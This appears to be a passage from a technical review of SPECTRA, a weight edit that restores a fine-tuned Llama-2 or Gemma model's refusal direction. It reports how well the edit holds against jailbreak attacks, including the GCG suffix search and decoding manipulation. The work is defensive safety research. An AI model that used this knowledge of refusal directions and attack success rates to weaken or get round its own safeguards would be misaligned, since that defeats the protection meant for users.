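They first find the refusal direction *r* in the original chat model, by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. Next they run harmful prompts through the adapted model and record the outputs of a weight matrix *W*. A standard decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of those outputs, and a matrix Π keeps only the part of an output that lies along them. The new weights are

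$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^{\top} \Pi W$$

If the old matrix produced the output *h*, the new one produces

$$h' = h + \beta r, \qquad \beta = \alpha\, r^{\top} \Pi h$$

The edit therefore pushes the output along the refusal direction by an amount β that depends on the request. The push should be strong for a harmful request, because much of *h* should lie in the part that Π keeps, and close to zero for a harmless one. The edit is permanent and adds no computation when the model runs, whereas CMRM, the correction for attached images, has to compute its shift at that point.

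The algebra doesn't guarantee that the edit leaves harmless requests alone. Chhabra and colleagues calculate Π from harmful prompts only, and the directions that dominate those outputs could be ones that almost any text activates, so only testing can show whether the edit is selective. They report a negligible change in false refusals.

They also compared two refusal directions, using a simpler version of the edit that leaves out Π, on a Llama-2-Chat model that other researchers had adapted to medicine. The model already refused all 100 plain AdvBench prompts, so they tested it with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. The attack succeeded 31% of the time before the edit, 25% after adding the adapted model's own refusal direction, and 4% after adding the original model's direction at the same layer.

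The original direction evidently still worked after medical training, which fits the view that adaptation weakens a model's use of its refusal mechanism without destroying it. The edit did not help against every attack. When attackers instead manipulated how the model selected words, the edit lowered their success rate from 18.4% to 10.8% without the usual chat formatting but raised it from 1.4% to 2.8% with that formatting.

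Chhabra and colleagues applied SPECTRA to medical, legal and financial versions of Llama-2 and to medical and financial versions of Gemma 2. Two other repairs, RefusalGuard and SafeAnchor, have also been tested on specialist models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal less reliably in reasoning models, so long reasoning would be a harder test for SPECTRA.
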